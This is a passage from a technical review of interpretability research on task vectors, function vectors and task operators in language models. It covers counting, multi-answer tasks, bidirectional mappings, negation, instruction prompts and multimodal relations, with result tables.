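The two kinds of information overlap. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers trained classifiers on the other format tokens and tested them on the second colon. The classifiers were right every time on tasks with a single answer and about 75–80% of the time on list operations, where guessing would be right 6% of the time. So the second colon has much the same task label as the other tokens, plus something that lets the model act on it. The two kinds aren't fully separate, because inserting the first colon's state at the second partly restored some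 tasks.

This pattern appeared in all six models, from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Larger models showed no sign of keeping a transferable task state throughout the prompt.

### Counting

In the counting tasks, the model must count how many of three words are colours or how many are fruits. For "snake, gold, indigo", the correct answer for colours is "two". Gemma 3 models improve substantially with more examples, but their vectors still recover less than half of few-shot accuracy at every size, as do those of Qwen3. Even this may overstate how much the vectors convey about the task, because three words allow only a few possible counts, and a vector that conveyed just "answer with a small number" would often be right by chance.

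Vectors did benefit from more examples on two other tasks, which asked for the position of the colour in a list ("monkey, oryx, white" gives "third") and the number of letters in a word. Recognising colours and answering with a number are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacles. Counting also requires the model to combine its judgements about several words. Li and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't compress this kind of tracking into one token, or that an inserted vector can't restart it.

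The order of the tokens may also matter. In an ordinary prompt, the examples come before the query, so the model can already process "gold" as something to be counted. An inserted vector takes effect only at the final colon. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the states at "snake", "gold" and "indigo" are the same as they would be without any examples. The model then has to do all the task-specific processing at the final colon.

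The failure on counting persists in larger models, though it may shrink a little. Li and colleagues plot the recovery rates without listing them, so a small change would be hard to see.

### Tasks with several answers

Some of Li and colleagues' tasks require several answers in a row. In one, the model has to name a capital, give an antonym and identify a manufacturer, so "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch" becomes "Banjul, light, Nintendo". The researchers inserted the vector at the colon and scored each answer separately, using only queries for which the model had given every answer correctly with eight examples. In every model, the vector produced the first answer in these mixed tasks but not the later ones.

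The information for the later answers forms at the commas, so inserting the state of a matching comma can produce the next answer. Copying the colon's state to a comma instead gave the right next answer at most 0.4% of the time. With the matching comma's state, any answers after the next one were right at most 1.6% of the time, so each comma's state seems to carry the information for only one answer. Even for that answer, accuracy was lower than for the same task on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later subtask is spread over the colon and the comma.

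One vector can sometimes represent more than one operation, so the number of operations doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Todd and colleagues found vectors that made a model select the last country in a list and name its capital, which takes two operations but gives only one answer.

Vectors also stayed effective for longer on some tasks that repeat one operation, such as giving three antonyms, or that rearrange a whole list. The model's own output could explain part of this. Once it has written "rise" as the first answer to "fall, everybody, intact", the text contains an example of an antonym, which can guide the second answer. In a mixed task, a first answer such as "Banjul" doesn't indicate that an antonym should come next. A vector that seems to support three answers may therefore have only started a pattern, which the model then continued from the text.

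The loss of accuracy over successive answers appeared in both families and did not disappear in the largest models.

### Mappings that run in both directions

A single vector can also fail when the answer is just one letter. Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch each letter's case. Their toy model has a rank-one limit that rules out most two-way mappings, and these tasks test that limit.

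The smallest case needs only two dimensions. Let "a" be the vector $(1, 0)$ and "A" the vector $(0, 1)$. One example of "a → A" gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly turns "a" into "A" but turns "A" into zero. Adding the matrix for "A → a" solves the problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

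The sum swaps the two letters, but it has rank two. Blending the examples before making the matrix doesn't help. Any rank-one matrix can be written as $W = pq^\top$, so it turns every input into a multiple of $p$. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $p$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and has to return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore map two vectors to each other only if they are equal or differ only in sign.

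Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in Llama-7B. Each cell gives accuracy with ten examples, followed by accuracy with the task vector.

| Mapping | Forwards | Backwards | Both directions mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% |
| Present to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
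| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

The vectors do well when all the queries go in one direction and much worse when the queries mix both directions. On changing case, the vector led the model to produce the right letter, but in upper or lower case almost at random. This is the clearest failure in the table, because the model does the task perfectly from examples. On past tenses, the model itself gets only 52% of the mixed queries right, so the vector isn't the only problem.

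Two tasks kept most of their accuracy. With the vector, accuracy was 98% for copying a letter and 73% for antonyms, compared with 83% for antonyms from examples. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, with antonyms as the case where $y = -x$. However, the accuracies don't show that a language model stores opposites as negatives of each other.

The results fit the theory but don't establish it, because a task vector can also fail on mixed directions due to how researchers extract it. If the prompt they extract it from ends in a lower-case dummy query, the state at the final arrow may already represent "answer in capitals". Inserting that state would then help on lower-case queries and hurt on upper-case ones, giving about 50% accuracy overall even if the later layers could use a vector for "change the case".

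Dong and colleagues also tried inserting several vectors into Llama-13B. In prompts with one to four examples, they replaced the state at every arrow instead of only the last. On two-way mappings, this raised accuracy by one to two points over a single vector, for example from 70.4% to 72.5% with four examples. The small gain is only weak evidence against rank being the main obstacle, because the visible examples had already relaxed the rank limit.

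In prompts without examples, the Llama-13B vector averaged 50.7% on the two-way mappings, while four ordinary examples gave 67.2%. So the problem also exists in a model larger than 7B. The results of the two experiments are reported differently, so they don't show whether the gap is smaller in the larger model.

### Negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on identifying the negating word in a sentence and its scope, which is the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not", and its scope is "not call customer service often". The tests for scope used several answer formats, such as copying the scope out, putting it in brackets or giving only its last word.

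The evaluation used only the sentences that each model handled correctly with ten examples. The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on finding the negating word. They reached between 0% and 50% on finding the scope, depending on the model, format and type of vector. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors here.

The high scores for the negating word are weak evidence that task vectors can locate it in a sentence. The only negating words in the dataset were "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector could produce many correct answers just by making those words more likely. This explanation would be consistent with task vectors working best on this task in late layers, where the inserted state has the most control over the answer.

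The researchers give two possible reasons for the failure on scope. Extracting several tokens may be hard to represent as a task, or the models may not learn the concept of scope well from examples. The first reason seems insufficient on its own, because the vector also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word of the scope. The second has some support from ordinary in-context learning. With ten examples, GPT-J found the last word of the scope 24.5% of the time and Qwen3-4B 32.6%, while a simple heuristic scored 56.9%. Even the correct answers that remain after filtering may not come from an understanding of scope.

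GPT-J and Qwen3-4B come from different families and are close in size, so this study says nothing about whether larger models do better.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also specify a task by describing it, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted function vectors to such prompts. They had a large language model write instructions for 50 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues, and recorded each head's average output on the five instructions that worked best. They scored the heads as Todd and colleagues did, but replaced the shuffled examples with irrelevant text or an instruction for another task. They then built the vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads.

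Function vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, with stronger effects in instruction-tuned models. But the heads identified from instructions were mostly different from those identified from examples. The two lists of 20 heads shared seven in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. This overlap is small but greater than chance, which would give less than one shared head in the 8B model.

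In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found only with examples, but in the instruction-tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. The example heads also had higher causal scores, which suggests that the model's response to instructions is spread more widely.

The scoring may explain part of the difference between the lists. Unlike shuffled examples, irrelevant text doesn't show what kind of answer to give, so a head that conveys only the kind of answer could score well with instructions and badly with examples.

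Different heads could also write similar information to the residual stream, so vectors built from different heads may still represent the task in the same way. Davidson and colleagues tested this by adding both vectors at once. In most models, the pair worked better than either vector alone, as one would expect if the vectors contained different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

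Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads from one ranking with average outputs from the other type of prompt. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts generally did better than the reverse combination. This suggests that the instruction heads play a minor part when the model reads examples, while the example heads contribute less when it reads instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model uses partly overlapping mechanisms for the two types of prompt, but they acknowledge that there might be a common representation that function vectors don't capture.

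The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Instruction vectors helped less in Llama 3.2 1B than in the larger models. The 3B model had seven shared heads and the 8B model had four, but the two models come from different releases and were trained differently, so this isn't good evidence that the two mechanisms are more separate in larger models.

### Replacing the vector with a task operator

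All of these vectors are the same for every query, and most interventions use them at a single token. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, changed both features. They start from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head. If $u$ is the head's output with examples in the prompt and $u'$ is its output with those examples hidden, then

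$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, and $b$ is what the head collects from the examples. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the examples. Then $w$ is 0.2, and the output consists of one-fifth of what the head would otherwise have produced, plus $b$. Adding a function vector to the residual stream supplies the new information but leaves the usual output at full strength.

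A task operator stores $w$ and $b$ for every head, averaged over a set of queries. The researchers record one operator for each format token, one for the words of the query and one for the tokens of the answer. They apply these operators throughout a prompt without examples and while the model writes its answer. Although $w$ and $b$ are fixed, their effect depends on the query because $w$ multiplies the head's current output.

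The improvement is largest on tasks that require the model to work through a sequence. None of the models in the table got any answers right on these two tasks without examples or an intervention.

| Task and model | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reverse, Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Reverse, Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
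| Reverse, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 31.3% |
| Reverse, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Deduplicate, Qwen3-4B | 24.2% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| Deduplicate, Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Deduplicate, Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| Deduplicate, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |

Single vectors almost always fail at reversing a sequence, but the function vector does surprisingly well at removing duplicates in Qwen3. The clearest sign that a failure shrinks with size comes from reversing in Qwen3, where the function vector recovers none of the accuracy from examples in the 4B model and 31% of it in the 8B model. From the smaller to the larger Llama model, the share rises only from 7% to 13% on reversing and stays at 6–7% on removing duplicates. Two sizes per family, up to 8 billion parameters, are too few to establish a trend.

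The operator also worked on longer reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 37.9% to 75.8%, close to the 80.1% the model reached with examples. The task vector gave 41.3%. The operator generally helped little or not at all where examples also had little or no benefit.

Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of the operator in Qwen3-4B. On translation, the format tokens alone matched the full operator's 67.2%. On reversing, they reached only 7.8%. Adding the query tokens raised this to 18.0%, and adding the answer tokens as well raised it to 39.1%. This supports the idea that some tasks require the examples to change how the model processes the query, which a vector at the final colon can't do.

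When they applied only $w$ or only $b$ at the format tokens, accuracy on translation fell to zero. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the scaling is essential. That seems right for their method, but adding or inserting a plain vector can still work, since the ordinary task vector scored 43.8% on the same translation task. Using $b$ alone may fail because applying it in every layer without reducing the head's usual output disturbs the model too much.

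### A missing representation or a poor extraction

A failed insertion might mean that the researchers extracted the wrong vector, even though the model represents the task well. This happened in Qwen3-4B, where Xiong and colleagues' function vector scored 0% on translation and the task vector scored 43.8%. Someone who had tried only the function vector might have concluded that the model had no transferable representation of translation.

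Li and colleagues repeated these experiments on tasks with several answers using function vectors in Qwen3, adding them to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The vectors again formed mainly at the second colon and mostly supported only the first answer of a mixed task, so overwriting had not caused the earlier failure by erasing useful information from the colon. The results at the commas show that the model represents the later subtasks at other tokens.

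Reversing a sequence is similar. The task operator recovers most of the accuracy from information averaged over many queries, so the model must have a reusable representation of the task. That representation is spread over the format, the query and the answer, and choosing better heads at the final colon probably wouldn't capture all of it.

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* also tested function vectors in two models that process images, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The models had to name the object above, below or beside another object in a picture. With the extracted vector, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% on objects that had not appeared during extraction or training. Optimising the vector on separate examples, without changing the model, raised accuracy to 72.2%. The same procedure raised OpenFlamingo's accuracy only from 11% to 13.6%.

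With ordinary in-context learning from four examples, Qwen3-VL scored only 21.3%, slightly below its score with the extracted vector. The extracted vector had therefore captured about as much as the model gained from the examples, and the optimisation found a better representation than the examples normally produce. The method also extends to visual relations, including new combinations of them. A weighted sum of vectors for simple directions gave Qwen3-VL 45.1% on diagonal relations such as "above left", compared with 28.7% for four examples. Both models have about 4 billion parameters, so they don't allow a comparison by size.

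The failures on counting and the two-way mappings were observed with extracted vectors, so a better single vector may exist. Optimising a vector for each task would show whether the later layers can use one. If an optimised vector let a model count colours, the extracted vector's failure would be due to the information the model stores at the final colon after reading the examples, or to how researchers extract it. If no vector worked at the colon but an intervention on the words of the list did, the model would need the task information before it reached the colon.
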